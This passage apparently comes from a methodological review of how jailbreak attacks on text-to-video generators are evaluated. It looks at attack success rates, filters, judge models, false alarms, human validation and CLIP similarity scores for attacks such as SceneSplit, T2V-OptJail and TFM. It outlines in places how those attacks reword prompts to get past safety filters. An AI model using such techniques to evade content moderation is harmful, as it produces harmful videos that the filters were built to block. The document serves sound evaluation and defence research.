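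They ran the reduced versions on 25 requests per category instead of the 50 in the main test. A 36-point drop is too large to be chance variation from the smaller sample. At least four other explanations are possible, and a stage-by-stage log could help separate them.

| Explanation | What the log would show after removal of the step |
|---|---|
| Hailuo does have an input filter | More attempts blocked at the prompt |
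| Explicit wording leads to more explicit videos, which the output filter catches | More videos withheld after generation |
| The wording changes what the generator depicts, or a hidden rewriter makes explicit prompts safer | More videos released but harmless |
| Hailuo's system changed between the tests | Different results for the same plain requests on the two dates |

The results on Hailuo suggest that the ASR depends on more than whether a prompt passes the filters. The benchmark's prompts reached 33% without any rewording, while TFM without the softening step reached 24%. If the softening step only hid explicit words, removing it should leave a prompt about as easy to block as the original, and the ASR should be close to 33%. The rest of TFM's rewording removes detail from the request, which could make the videos less harmful. But the evidence for this is thin, because the two figures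 were almost equal on PixVerse, at 27% and 28%.

Removing the step reduced the ASR for pornography from 91% to 33% across all four systems. Chen and colleagues attribute this to keyword-based moderation, but an output filter that catches explicit clips would produce the same drop. Without counts for each stage, the results don't show which explanation is more likely.

### Filters added by researchers

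Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by adding their own filters to an open model. They can then see which filter acted, watch the withheld videos and repeat the test with the filters off. They can also generate videos for prompts that the input filter rejected, to test whether the two filters are independent. Yang and colleagues added filters to the image generator Stable Diffusion, including one that blocked cats and dogs, to study evasion without producing harmful images.

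Liu and colleagues could have done the same when they added two filters to Open-Sora, but they report only the combined result. They also suggest that Open-Sora's high ASR compared with the commercial systems may be due to permissive moderation. They supplied that moderation themselves, so a stricter filter setting might have reversed the ranking.

The choice of filter can change a result substantially. In *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (2026), DACA's re-use ASR on one set of prompts ranges from about 35% to 83%, depending on the filter. Filters can also become outdated. *Reason2Attack* uses the text and image filters that performed best in SneakyPrompt, so a 2025 attack was tested against filters selected in 2023. Deng and Chen report that DALL·E 3 and Midjourney were already using language models to check prompts by late 2023.

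An added filter may also target the wrong kind of harm. Liu and colleagues' not-safe-for-work image classifier is unlikely to stop a realistic video of a politician or a false news event. T2V-OptJail's ASR on Open-Sora was 92% for public figures but 52% for pornography, which fits this explanation. However, it was only 44% for copyright, which such a classifier should also miss.

A study that uses an added filter as a stand-in should name the classifier and its threshold, and report how many harmless prompts and videos the filter blocks. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the attack succeeded because it was strong or because the filter was weak.

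### How an ASR became a "filter bypass rate"

In February 2026, AIM Intelligence (2026), whose chief technology officer co-wrote the SceneSplit paper, claimed a "77-84% Filter Bypass Rate" in the headline of a press release. The figures are the ASRs for Luma, Veo 2, Kling and Hailuo. In the body of the release, the company correctly calls them success rates and adds the 68.6% for Sora 2, which is below the headline range.

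The true bypass rate per request must be at least as high as the ASR, because every harmful video that reached the researchers had passed the filters, and some harmless ones probably had too. The rate per adversarial prompt could be far lower. Lee and colleagues report an average of 5.54 attempts on Veo 2. If that average covers all 220 requests, they made about 1,219 attempts, of which 172 succeeded. Those 172 passed the filters, but Lee and colleagues don't report how many of the other 1,047 did, so the bypass rate per prompt could be anywhere from 14% to 100%.

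The SceneSplit paper describes filters that check the finished video, although AIM Intelligence also claims that current commercial filters examine only the input prompt.

The press release cites a rise from 0% to 60% for pornography on Hailuo as evidence of progress. It attributes the 0% to "existing methods", but that is the score of the benchmark's prompts. RPG-RT, an earlier attack that Lee and colleagues also tested, reached 20%. On LTX-Video, which had no filter to bypass, SceneSplit raised the ASR in the same category by 70 percentage points.

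## Judging whether a released video is harmful

After a system releases a video, the scorer still has to decide whether the video is harmful. Attack studies usually leave this to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The researchers extract still frames from the video, send them to the model with instructions on what counts as harmful, and ask for a label or a score. If they ask for a score, they also need a threshold above which the video counts as harmful.

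To evaluate SceneSplit, Lee and colleagues follow T2VSafetyBench in asking GPT-4o for a score from 0 to 100, and count 60 or more as a success. For TFM, Chen and colleagues count the whole video as unsafe if any sampled frame is unsafe. Of two newer studies, *Between Safe Boundaries* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a verdict from GPT-5, and *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model small enough for researchers to run on their own hardware.

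| Study | Frames the judge sees | Judge | What counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | A sampled sequence | GPT-4o | Score of 60 or more out of 100 |
| Chen and colleagues | One every half second, about ten per clip | GPT-4o | Any unsafe frame |
| Peng and colleagues | One per second, plus the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-5's overall verdict |
| Cao and colleagues | Eight, in order | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Score above 50 out of 100 |

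All four judges receive only stills, without the soundtrack, so a clip of a man shouting racial slurs from a lectern would look harmless to them.

### What a score of 60 means

The threshold for calling a clip harmful on a scale from 0 to 100 is a convention, and a score of 60 doesn't mean that 60% of people would call the clip harmful. A clip that scores 55 is harmless under SceneSplit's rule and would be harmful under Cao and colleagues' rule, although a 55 from one model may not mean the same as a 55 from another. If many clips score close to the threshold, moving it slightly could change the ASR a lot. Publishing the ASR at several thresholds, such as 40, 60 and 80, would show whether it does.

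Lee and colleagues justify using GPT-4o as a judge by citing its "high correlation with human judgments", but give no figure. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the judge's threshold for harm is right. If people find harm in 10%, 20% and 30% of the videos in three categories and the judge finds it in 30%, 40% and 50%, the correlation is perfect but every rate is 20 points too high.

In Miao and colleagues' results for Open-Sora on the 14-category version of T2VSafetyBench, GPT-4o's scores were at least 20 points too low for dynamic variation and at least 19 points too high for coherent context, compared with the human assessors' scores. An average over all categories could hide both errors.

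### False alarms across frames and attempts

A false alarm is a harmless frame or video that the judge labels harmful. If the probability of a false alarm is f on each of n chances, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Even a small error rate grows quickly when one positive label is enough.

| False-alarm rate | Number of chances | Probability of at least one false alarm |
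|---|---|---|
| 1% per frame | 10 frames | About 10% per video |
| 5% per video | 15 attempts | About 54% per request |
| 1% per frame | 10 frames in each of 15 attempts | About 78% per request |

The first row corresponds to TFM's frame sampling and the second to SceneSplit's limit on attempts. The third row is a hypothetical study that combines them. All three rows apply only to requests for which the attack never produces a harmful video, since a request that does produce one cannot be a false success.

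In practice, a judge's errors are correlated across frames, which lowers these figures. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a judge that mistakes ketchup for blood in one frame will probably do so in the next. If ten frames effectively give the judge only three independent chances to err, a 1% false-alarm rate per frame becomes about 3% per video instead of 10%.

The same applies to repeated attempts at one request. Suppose the judge's 5% average false-alarm rate comes entirely from a tenth of the requests, where it wrongly flags half the videos. Over 15 attempts per request, it will almost certainly raise a false alarm on each of those requests and never on the rest. The false-alarm rate per request is then about 10%, which is lower than 54% but still twice the rate per video.

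SceneSplit recorded 172 successes in about 1,219 attempts on Veo 2. Lee and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4o wrongly flagged harmless videos, but if it flagged 5% of them, up to 55 of those successes could be false alarms, and the true attack success rate could be as low as 53% instead of 78.2%. There would be fewer false alarms if filters blocked many of the attempts, because a blocked attempt leaves no video to misjudge.

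The any-frame rule still makes sense because harm may appear only briefly. If a judge recognises a harmful frame half the time and three of the sampled frames are harmful, the rule catches the video in 87.5% of cases, again assuming independent errors. It misses harm that falls between sampled frames. A flash lasting a fifth of a second has a 40% chance of landing on a sampled frame if frames are sampled every half second, and a 20% chance if they are sampled every second. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may miss such content and may also be too harsh on borderline cases.

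### When the judge also steers the attack

SceneSplit uses the judge's score both to guide its search and to calculate the final ASR. After a failed attempt, a language model uses the score as feedback for the next rewording, and the search stops as soon as a video reaches 60.

Using GPT-4o's score to guide the search and decide when it stops biases the attack success rate (ASR) upward in two ways. First, if GPT-4o wrongly judges a video harmful, the search stops and records a success. Second, the search favours prompts that raise the score, and these may produce videos that look harmful to GPT-4o but not to a person, for example because of red lighting or a sinister facial expression. A fixed set of prompts would trigger some of these errors by accident, but a search can make them more frequent.

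GPT-4o also writes the adversarial prompts in SceneSplit. To test whether the attack depends on this, Lee and colleagues had Qwen-30B and Gemini 2.5 Pro write the prompts instead, and the ASR on Veo 2 stayed between 76.4% and 78.6%. They report no similar test with a different judge, which would have been more informative about the bias.

The simplest remedy is to grade the final videos again with a judge that was not used in the search. Suppose an attack makes 15 attempts at each of 100 requests and never produces anything harmful. If the judge guiding the search has a 5% false-alarm rate, it would still record about 54 successes. A second judge with the same error rate but independent errors would confirm only about three of them. It would confirm more if it tended to make the same mistakes as the first.

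Peng and colleagues use GPT-5 only to grade the attack, and other models to guide it. Most of their search uses text alone. A moderation model checks candidate prompts, and a language model estimates how harmful the implied scene would be. They generate videos only for the best candidates, have VideoLLaMA2-7B describe each video, and score the description. The attack needs an average of only 2.46 videos per request on Veo 3.1, which leaves fewer opportunities for false alarms. Its attack success rate ranges from 60.4% on Sora 2 to 69.6% on Veo 3.1.

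The grader, GPT-5, is not fully independent of the attack. GPT-5.2, which rewrites the prompts, comes from the same developer and may share some of its errors. Peng and colleagues do not name the model that estimates harm during the search. GPT-5 also receives the prompt along with the frames, so the wording could affect how it grades an ambiguous clip. The main paper reports no human check of its grades.

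Their study still provides some evidence of how large the bias is, because they also ran SceneSplit on Kling and Sora 2, which Lee and colleagues had tested. The table covers the 11 categories the studies share. The averages for Peng and colleagues are calculated from their category results.

| System and prompts | ASR in Lee and colleagues (GPT-4o steers and grades) | ASR in Peng and colleagues (GPT-5 grades) |
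|---|---|---|
| Kling, unmodified prompts | 37.2% | 41.5% |
| Kling, SceneSplit | 78.6% | 65.6% |
| Sora 2, unmodified prompts | 30.5% | 37.3% |
| Sora 2, SceneSplit | 68.6% | 61.1% |

With GPT-5 as the judge instead of GPT-4o, the unmodified prompts scored higher and SceneSplit scored lower, so SceneSplit's gain shrank from about 40 points to 24. A stricter judge alone should have lowered both scores. This pattern would be expected if a shared judge had inflated the original results. But Peng and colleagues may also have run a weaker version of SceneSplit, a competing attack, the two teams drew different requests, and the providers may have changed their filters between the two studies.

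The newer figures also need some caution. Peng and colleagues report using 50 requests per category, so every rate should be a multiple of 2%. But three of their rates for unmodified prompts on Veo 3.1 are 5%, 41% and 55%, which suggests a different sample or an average over several runs.

### Harm that lies in the order of frames

Suppose an early frame shows a man standing behind a woman at the top of a staircase, and a later one shows her lying at the bottom. Either frame alone could come from a harmless film, but in sequence they suggest that he pushed her. Cao and colleagues studied how often this kind of harm gets past a filter that checks frames one at a time.

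If a filter scores every frame separately and blocks the video when the highest score exceeds a threshold, shuffling the frames cannot change the result, because the highest score stays the same. A filter that accepts a harmless shuffled version of a harmful video must therefore also accept the original. A judge that follows the any-frame rule has the same limitation.

The experiment used 123 requests from T2VSafetyBench, 52 for sequential actions and 71 for coherent context. LTX-Video generated the videos, a keyword filter screened the prompts, and an image classifier, Q16, checked eight of the 97 frames in each clip. A video counted as a success if it passed both filters and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave it a harm score above 50. The experiment compared unmodified prompts with a paraphrase, a scene-splitting method and a search designed to find clips of this kind. Each version was used to make four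 videos, each with a different random seed.

Unmodified prompts succeeded in at least one of four videos for 32.7% of the sequential-action requests, and 12.5% of the individual videos succeeded. The search succeeded for 44.2% of requests, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that 52 requests are too few to tell whether it is real. Coherent-context requests almost never succeeded with any method.

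The absolute rates are uncertain because Cao and colleagues set Q16's threshold using only 30 harmless clips. When they resampled those clips, the threshold ranged from 0.28 to 0.88, and the rate for unmodified prompts ranged from 27% to 62%. The filters are also a reconstruction from public tools, so the results don't show how often a commercial service would miss the same videos.

Across all four methods, 107 videos succeeded. Cao and colleagues then ran Q16 on all 97 frames of each. In 35 videos, it flagged an unsafe frame that the eight-frame sample had missed, and in the other 72 it passed every frame. Checking every frame would therefore have caught about a third of the videos, though some of those 35 could be false alarms, since a classifier has many more chances to err on 97 frames than on eight.

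These results raise a question about the ASR reported for TFM on sequential-action harm. Single frames should not show this kind of harm, so a judge that labels frames one by one should rarely find it, yet Chen and colleagues report an ASR of 54% to 70%. Either their videos contained frames that were unsafe on their own, or GPT-4o labeled safe frames unsafe, or it was given more than one frame at a time. Publishing the frame that triggered each unsafe label would show which explanation is correct.

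Cao and colleagues also found that grading the same video a search has selected can overstate the search's success rate. In an early run on 60 requests, the search appeared to succeed 46.7% of the time, compared with 11.7% for unmodified prompts. When they made new videos from the selected prompts with different seeds, only 7.5% succeeded. The search had picked prompts that happened to produce a harmful video once, which even a perfect judge would not prevent.

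Selection does not explain the whole drop, because the rate for unmodified prompts, which involve no selection, also fell, from 11.7% to 5.3%. The later test also used 123 requests instead of 60. The 46.7% figure fairly describes what an attacker obtains by generating many videos and keeping the best, and is misleading only as an estimate of how often the selected prompt works.

### How people rated the same clips

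To check their judge, Cao and colleagues recruited crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the results of 110. The study used 61 clips that had passed the filters and been labeled harmful by the judge, along with 64 harmless control clips. Each worker saw the clips in only one format, such as the normal video or a shuffled version, and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly each clip showed the harm. A rating above 50 counted as a decision to block.

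The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between the judge and the majority of raters. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| What people saw | Harmful clips blocked | Controls blocked | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal video | 70.6% | 5.0% | 0.61 |
| Eight stills | 59.8% | 4.6% | 0.54 |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% | 0.07 |
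| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% | 0.10 |
| Single frame | 9.8% | 4.6% | 0.20 |

People blocked the normal videos 11 percentage points more often than the eight stills taken from the same clips and shown in the same order. Some of the harm was apparently visible only in motion, so a judge that works from eight frames will miss it.

When the judge labeled a normal video harmful, the majority of raters agreed 87% of the time. But it labeled 54% of the shuffled clips harmful, while the majority of raters did so for only 11%. It must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 48% of the shuffled clips that people considered harmless. Its labels seem to have depended largely on what was in the frames, and much less on their order than people's labels did.

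The control clips did not reveal this weakness, because the judge flagged none of them in any form. They came from harmless prompts and were probably easy to recognise as harmless. A validation sample also needs harmless clips that resemble harmful ones. When the harm depends on order, shuffling is a simple way to produce them.

Cao and colleagues measured the 87% on clips they had saved during the study, most of which came from the search and none from unmodified prompts, so the judge may be more or less accurate on videos that unmodified prompts produce. The question raters answered may also have influenced their ratings. It used the same description as the judge's instructions. For sequential actions, that description refers to harm that "emerges only from the SEQUENCE of frames", and a person looking at a single frame could hardly say yes to that.

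The description names a type of harm, not the requested act, so neither the ratings nor the judge's scores measure whether a clip matches its request.

### Different judges, different results

Liu and colleagues had both GPT-4o and people judge the videos from T2V-OptJail. They report that the attack improved on the best earlier method by 11.4% when GPT-4o judged and by 10.0% when people did. The first figure matches the gain on Open-Sora, the largest gain among the four systems, and the second probably comes from Open-Sora too. On that system, at least, the attack's advantage seems to depend little on whether GPT-4o or people judge the videos.

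GPT-4o and human raters can report similar success rates while disagreeing on many individual videos. In one set of results for pornography on Pika, GPT-4o's rate was 30% and the human rate was 38%, or 15 and 19 successes out of 50 requests. They could have disagreed on as few as four videos, if people confirmed all 15 of GPT-4o's successes, or as many as 34, if the two had no successes in common. To distinguish these cases, a study has to report how many videos both called harmful, how many only one did, and how many neither did.

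*RunawayEvil* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used three model judges on the same attacks. The paper is about image-to-video systems, but the problem of judging the output is the same. The table shows the attack success rates (ASRs) for the Wan model on 200 everyday photographs with captions. SneakyPrompt, PGJ and DACA were designed to attack image generators, and Wang and colleagues adapted them.

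| Attack | Qwen-VL | LLaVA-Next | Gemma-3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 23.0% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| PGJ | 31.5% | 42.5% | 24.5% |
| DACA | 11.0% | 41.0% | 16.5% |
| RunawayEvil | 86.0% | 81.0% | 93.0% |

DACA's success rate is almost four times as high when LLaVA-Next judges the videos as when Qwen-VL does. SneakyPrompt ranks above DACA with Qwen-VL as the judge but below it with the other two, and human labels would be needed to tell which ranking is right.

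LLaVA-Next gives the three adapted attacks higher scores than any other judge does, but it gives RunawayEvil the lowest. It therefore doesn't simply apply a looser standard of harm than the other judges, and a single adjustment per judge, such as subtracting ten points from every LLaVA-Next result, would not make the columns agree.

RunawayEvil ranks first with all three judges, by at least 38 points on this model, so its lead is unlikely to be due to one judge. The size of the lead is less certain because a model judge ends each attack as soon as it labels a video unsafe, as in SceneSplit. If each of the three judges also played this role in the runs it graded, every column has the same upward bias. The judges differed much less on MM-SafetyBench, a set of risky image-text pairs, where DACA's ASR on Wan ranged from 79% to 84%.

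### Validating the judge and correcting the ASR

The most direct way to validate a judge is to have people label a random sample of the study's videos. The sample should include videos the judge labeled harmless, because otherwise it cannot show whether the judge missed harmful ones. Several people should label each video independently, with the sound on, using the same written definition of harm as the judge. They should not know the judge's label or which attack produced the video.

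Suppose an attack tries each of 400 requests once. The system releases 300 videos, and the judge classifies 180 of them as harmful, so the ASR is 180/400, or 45%. People then label 100 videos drawn at random from the 180 judged harmful and another 100 from the 120 judged harmless.

| Judge's verdict | Videos | Sample labelled by people | Harmful according to people | Estimated harmful videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
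| Harmful | 180 | 100 | 85 | 153 |
| Harmless | 120 | 100 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 95 | 165 |

The corrected ASR is 165 out of 400, or 41%. If people had checked only the videos that the judge called harmful, the estimate would have been 153 out of 400, or 38%, because it would have left out the harmful videos that the judge missed. With sampling error, the 95% range for these 400 requests is roughly 39% to 43%.

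The same table yields the judge's error rates. It caught 153 of an estimated 165 harmful videos, a detection rate of 93%, and wrongly flagged 27 of 135 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%. With d for the detection rate, f for the false-alarm rate and q for the share of released videos that the judge calls harmful, the corrected share is

(q − f) / (d − f)

Here that is (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.93 − 0.20), or 55% of the 300 released videos, which is again 165. This version is useful when the labelled sample comes from another set of videos, but only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on both sets. When d and f are close, the judge can barely tell harmful videos from harmless ones, and the correction becomes very unstable.

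The 85% confirmation rate applies even less well to other attacks. If a weaker attack had 300 released videos, of which only 60 were harmful, the same judge with the same error rates would flag about 104 of them, and people would confirm only 54% of those as harmful. The weaker attack would have a judged ASR of 26% and a true ASR of 15%. The gap between the two attacks would be 19 points in judged ASR but 26 points in true ASR. False alarms can therefore make a weak attack look closer to a strong one than it is.

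Cao and colleagues correct their main result by multiplying it by the 87% confirmation rate, which lowers it from 32.7% to 28.5%. This accounts for false alarms but not for harmful videos that the judge missed. It also applies a per-video rate to a per-request result. The 32.7% represents 17 requests with 26 successful videos between them, so some requests had more than one and would still count as successes if one video were a false alarm. If the judge's errors were independent, the corrected figure would be between 29% and 30%. The difference is small here, but it grows when each request has many successful videos.

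An attack such as SceneSplit stops at the first video the judge counts as a success. To check the judge, human reviewers should label that final video for each successful request, and every released video for a sample of the failed requests, since the judge may have missed a harmful one. If the reviewers disagree with the judge about a final video, the request counts as a failure in the corrected ASR, even though the attack might have produced a harmful video if it had continued. Resuming the search from that point with the remaining attempts would show whether it does.

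## Scoring whether the video shows what was requested

Any claim about faithful success needs a separate check of the video against the request, and attack studies usually rely on a similarity score for this. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between two CLIP vectors, a and b, each of which is a long list of numbers:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a = (1, 2) and b = (2, 1), it is 4/5, or 0.8. Unrelated texts rarely score close to 0 in CLIP, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing what an unrelated pair would get.

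### Three possible comparisons

Let R be the request, A the adversarial prompt, V the video and f one of its frames. T and I are CLIP's text and image encoders, and L is a model that captions videos.

| What the scorer compares | Formula | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Request and adversarial prompt | cos(T(R), T(A)) | Everything the generator does with the prompt |
| Request and caption of the video | cos(T(R), T(L(V))) | Whatever the caption leaves out or gets wrong |
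| Request and individual frame | cos(T(R), I(f)) | Motion and the order of events |

In the footballer and statue example, an adversarial prompt that changes only the man's name will probably score very high against the request, although the video will show someone else. A roundabout description of the same man might score low and still produce the right video.

Captions have the advantage of describing the actual clip. But if the captioning model produces "a man paints a statue" whether the man is the footballer or a stranger, both clips get the same score. The model may also use milder words for sex or violence than the request does, which would lower the score of a faithful video. CLIP's text encoder also cuts off everything after 77 tokens (words or parts of words), so the end of a long request may not affect the score.

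Individual frames can show the footballer, the spray can and the painted statue, but not whether he did the painting. In the search behind T2V-OptJail, Liu and colleagues compare individual frames with the request. They treat frames whose similarity exceeds a threshold as unsafe and calculate the share that do. Because this measures only resemblance to the request, a harmless frame of the footballer smiling beside a clean statue could also pass the threshold.

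### Similar prompts, different videos

Li, Min and colleagues (2025), in *T2VAttack*, made small changes to the wording of harmless prompts and searched for those that moved the video furthest from the original description. They were not trying to obtain harmful content. They scored the videos with ViCLIP, a relative of CLIP that encodes a whole clip, and rescaled the result so that a cosine similarity of 0.364 counts as 100.

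The table shows what happened when they added a single word.

| Generator | Similarity of the two prompts | Video's match with the original prompt, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | 0.89 | 81.1 | 56.0 |
| CogVideoX | 0.90 | 79.8 | 55.1 |
| Open-Sora | 0.90 | 80.1 | 50.0 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.89 | 83.0 | 61.6 |

Replacing up to three words with synonyms had much the same effect. The prompts stayed at 0.81 to 0.84, and the video scores fell by 24 to 27 points. In one case, changing the ending of one verb made CogVideoX leave out the panda that the prompt was about.

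The size of the change to the prompt did not predict how far the video score fell. On ModelScope, the added word shifted the prompt's vector by an average cosine distance of 0.21 and lowered the video score by 25.1 points. Three versions of QueryFreeAdv, an older method designed for image generators, shifted the vector by 0.14 to 0.26 but lowered the score by only 2.3 to 3.3 points. Within each version, the rank correlation between the shift in the prompt and the fall in the video score was practically zero, between 0.01 and 0.08.

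These are close to worst cases, because the search tried 64 videos per prompt to find the most damaging word. An ordinary rewording with a similarity of 0.9 would probably harm the video less. ViCLIP's score is also an automatic measure and has errors. Even so, a high similarity between the request and the adversarial prompt is not evidence that the video is faithful to the request.

### The similarity scores for T2V-OptJail

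For their published results, Liu and colleagues compare each request with a caption generated by VideoLLaMA2 and average the similarity scores over all test prompts. Each cell below gives the ASR according to GPT-4o, followed by the average similarity score.

| System | Unmodified prompts | DACA | T2V-OptJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pika | 47.7%, 0.257 | 14.6%, 0.245 | 55.9%, 0.266 |
| Luma | 32.9%, 0.253 | 10.3%, 0.244 | 43.0%, 0.263 |
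| Kling | 29.3%, 0.251 | 7.3%, 0.240 | 37.9%, 0.257 |
| Open-Sora | 55.7%, 0.259 | 22.3%, 0.247 | 67.1%, 0.269 |

Liu and colleagues describe the score of 0.266 on Pika as high semantic consistency. DACA failed on about 93% of requests on Kling but still scored 0.240 there. The scores of an attack that hardly ever works and one that works two times in three differ by only 0.029.

The similarity scores also follow the ASR very closely. The three methods rank in the same order by either measure on every system, and the four systems rank in the same order by either measure for every method. Liu and colleagues do not report a correlation, but it is about 0.96 over the 12 pairs. A straight line fitted to the pairs rises from a similarity score of about 0.24 at an ASR of zero to about 0.28 at 100%.

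### Black videos in the average

One reason for this pattern may be the all-black videos that Liu and colleagues score whenever a filter blocks an attempt. The caption of a black video has little to do with the request, but its cosine with the request will not be zero. If r is the share of prompts for which the system releases a video, the average is

S = r × (average score of released videos) + (1 − r) × (average score of black videos)

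Suppose black videos score 0.23 and released videos score 0.28, whichever attack produced them. An attack that gets 20% of its videos released would average 0.24, and one that gets 80% released would average 0.27. This difference spans almost the whole range in the table, even though the released videos are equally faithful in both cases.

The scores for the unmodified prompts support the same conclusion. These prompts are the requests themselves, with nothing lost in rewording, so their videos should match the requests at least as well as those of any attack. But T2V-OptJail scores 0.006 to 0.010 higher on all four systems. Having more videos released, and so fewer black ones, would explain this, as would its search, which chooses prompts using the same kind of caption similarity.

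Fidelity and harm may also rise together because the requests describe harmful scenes, so a video that matches its request better is more likely to be harmful. *The Price of Consistency* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong this link can be. Its attack, DIVA, gives the generator a starting image as well as a text prompt. The paper reports tests of DIVA and six variants of the input, including the plain request, on the open-source model Wan. Across the seven inputs, the correlation between ASR and caption similarity is above 0.99, even though Wan apparently has no filters and so should not have blocked any prompts, which would have lowered the average.

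A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that black videos are responsible. The similarity score also isn't fully determined by the ASR. T2V-OptJail on Pika and the unmodified prompts on Open-Sora have almost the same ASR, 55.9% and 55.7%, but their similarity scores differ by 0.007, about a quarter of the table's range. In Liu and colleagues' tuning tests, some settings raised one measure and lowered the other.

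To tell the explanations apart, a reader would need the release rate, the average score of a black video, and the average score of released videos alone. Liu and colleagues publish none of these for the 12 pairs. With these figures, a reader could exclude the black videos and check whether T2V-OptJail still leads.

### SceneSplit's score of 0.53

Lee and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.5308 for SceneSplit, about twice the best score for T2V-OptJail. Both evaluations use CLIP's text encoder to compare the request with a caption of the video, but Lee and colleagues caption with VideoLLaMA3 instead of VideoLLaMA2 and use different requests. They also average over the videos generated during the search, so blocked attempts have no score.

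Leaving out blocked attempts is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In DIVA's tests, which also used VideoLLaMA3 captions, videos that began from an unrelated image averaged 0.380, well above every score for T2V-OptJail. The two scales must differ in some other way, perhaps in the version of CLIP. T2V-OptJail's scores of 0.24 to 0.27 would be more typical of comparing text with an image or a video, where Li, Min and colleagues put the top of the scale at 0.364. SceneSplit's higher score of 0.53 therefore does not show that it is the more faithful attack.

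SceneSplit's average also includes videos that the judge scored as safe. The 0.5308 average appears to come from Veo 2, because Lee and colleagues list it beside that system's 78.2% ASR. Only 172 of the roughly 1,219 attempts on Veo 2 succeeded. The 48 requests on which the attack failed would have used all 15 attempts each, or 720 in total. If every attempt produced a video, those failed requests would account for 59% of the videos in the average, and successes for only 14%.

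The average includes so few successful videos that it is a poor measure of how they scored. It would be about 0.53 if the successful videos averaged 0.40 and the rest 0.55, but it could also be about 0.53 if the successful ones averaged 0.70 and the rest 0.50. T2V-OptJail's average has a similar problem because it mixes successful videos with harmless ones and black ones.

Lee and colleagues also describe the variance of 0.0219 as exceptionally low and take it as evidence that the meaning stays stable during the search. Variance is in squared units, so its square root, the standard deviation of 0.15, is the figure to compare with the average. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, about a third of the videos fall outside the range from 0.38 to 0.68. The spread is wider in some categories, such as sequential actions, where the variance of 0.0423 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.21.

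In another experiment, they generated three videos from each of five SceneSplit prompts and compared the captions with one another. The average similarity was 0.92. It was still 0.76 to 0.78 when the prompt contained only one of the scenes, which allowed the videos to vary more. Captions by the same model share a style and a length, which probably raises these figures. The score of 0.53 between a short request and a long caption may be lower partly because they are different kinds of text.

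Unlike in T2V-OptJail, the similarity scores do not rise with the ASR across categories. Pornography has the highest similarity, 0.59, and the lowest ASR on Veo 2, 55%. The correlation over the 11 categories is about −0.35, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few points. This is only weak support for the idea that black videos drive the pattern in T2V-OptJail, because it compares categories rather than attacks.

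### A caption written before the video exists

DIVA uses a similarity score before there is any video. To avoid the cost of generating a clip for every candidate, Li, Xu and colleagues show the image and the text prompt to a vision-language model and ask it to predict a caption for the video. They then compute the cosine between the request and the predicted caption:

cos(T(R), T(predicted caption))

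Choosing between candidates this way takes little compute, but it cannot show whether the generator followed the prompt. If the prompt describes the footballer spraying the statue and the video shows him standing still, the predicted caption will probably describe him spraying it.

The predicted captions averaged a similarity of about 0.68, compared with 0.525 for captions of finished videos. Some of that difference may come from over-optimistic predictions. But a different model wrote the predictions (Qwen3-VL-8B instead of VideoLLaMA3), and its captions may be closer in style to the requests. Running both models on the same finished videos would show how much of the difference is due to style.

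When Li, Xu and colleagues let the attack choose among five candidates instead of three, its ASR fell from 74% to 67%, while the predicted similarity stayed at about 0.68. They conclude that the meaning was preserved. That may be true of the predictions, but the requests describe harmful scenes, so the drop in harmful videos suggests that fewer of the actual videos matched the requests. A paper that reports a similarity score should state whether it comes from predicted or real videos.

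### Giving the score a baseline

A similarity score is easier to interpret when the scorer knows what good and bad matches get on the same scale. The simplest way to get a baseline for bad matches is to score each request against the captions of videos made for other requests. Black videos need their own baseline if the study includes them in its average.

DIVA's control tests come close to this. The text prompt stayed the same while the starting image changed:

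| Starting image | Caption similarity | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the request | 0.380 | 28.6% |
| Blank white | 0.482 | 58.0% |
| Made for the attack | 0.525 | 73.7% |

The full gap between the scores for an unrelated image and a purpose-made one is 0.145. Completely unrelated videos might score below 0.380, because the text prompt in this test still described part of the requested scene.

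Baselines have to use the same requests, captioner and encoder as the attack. Li, Xu and colleagues obtained a caption similarity of 0.48 for plain text requests in one experiment on the Wan model. In another experiment on the same model, the average cosine distance they report implies a similarity of 0.41. The experiments used different samples and possibly different encoders. The 0.07 gap is larger than DIVA's 0.04 advantage over the plain request.

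Harmless lookalikes are a harder baseline than unrelated videos. For the footballer, the scorer could generate a clip of him cleaning the statue or standing beside it with a paintbrush. Suppose unrelated videos average 0.38, lookalikes 0.55, and videos that people have confirmed as faithful 0.60. An attack that averages 0.53 is (0.53 − 0.38) / (0.60 − 0.38), or 68%, of the way from unrelated to faithful. But it scores below the harmless lookalikes, so its average is no evidence that its videos show the vandalism.

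### Checking one element at a time

An average similarity score does not show which part of the request is missing. A scorer who has already listed the required elements can turn each one into a question about the clip, such as "Is the man recognisably this footballer?" or "Does he spray the statue?"

Researchers first developed this approach for images. *Towards A Better Metric for Text-to-Video Generation* (2024) describes TIFA, in which GPT-3 writes questions about a prompt and a second model answers them from the image. The paper extends the idea to video with questions that involve time.

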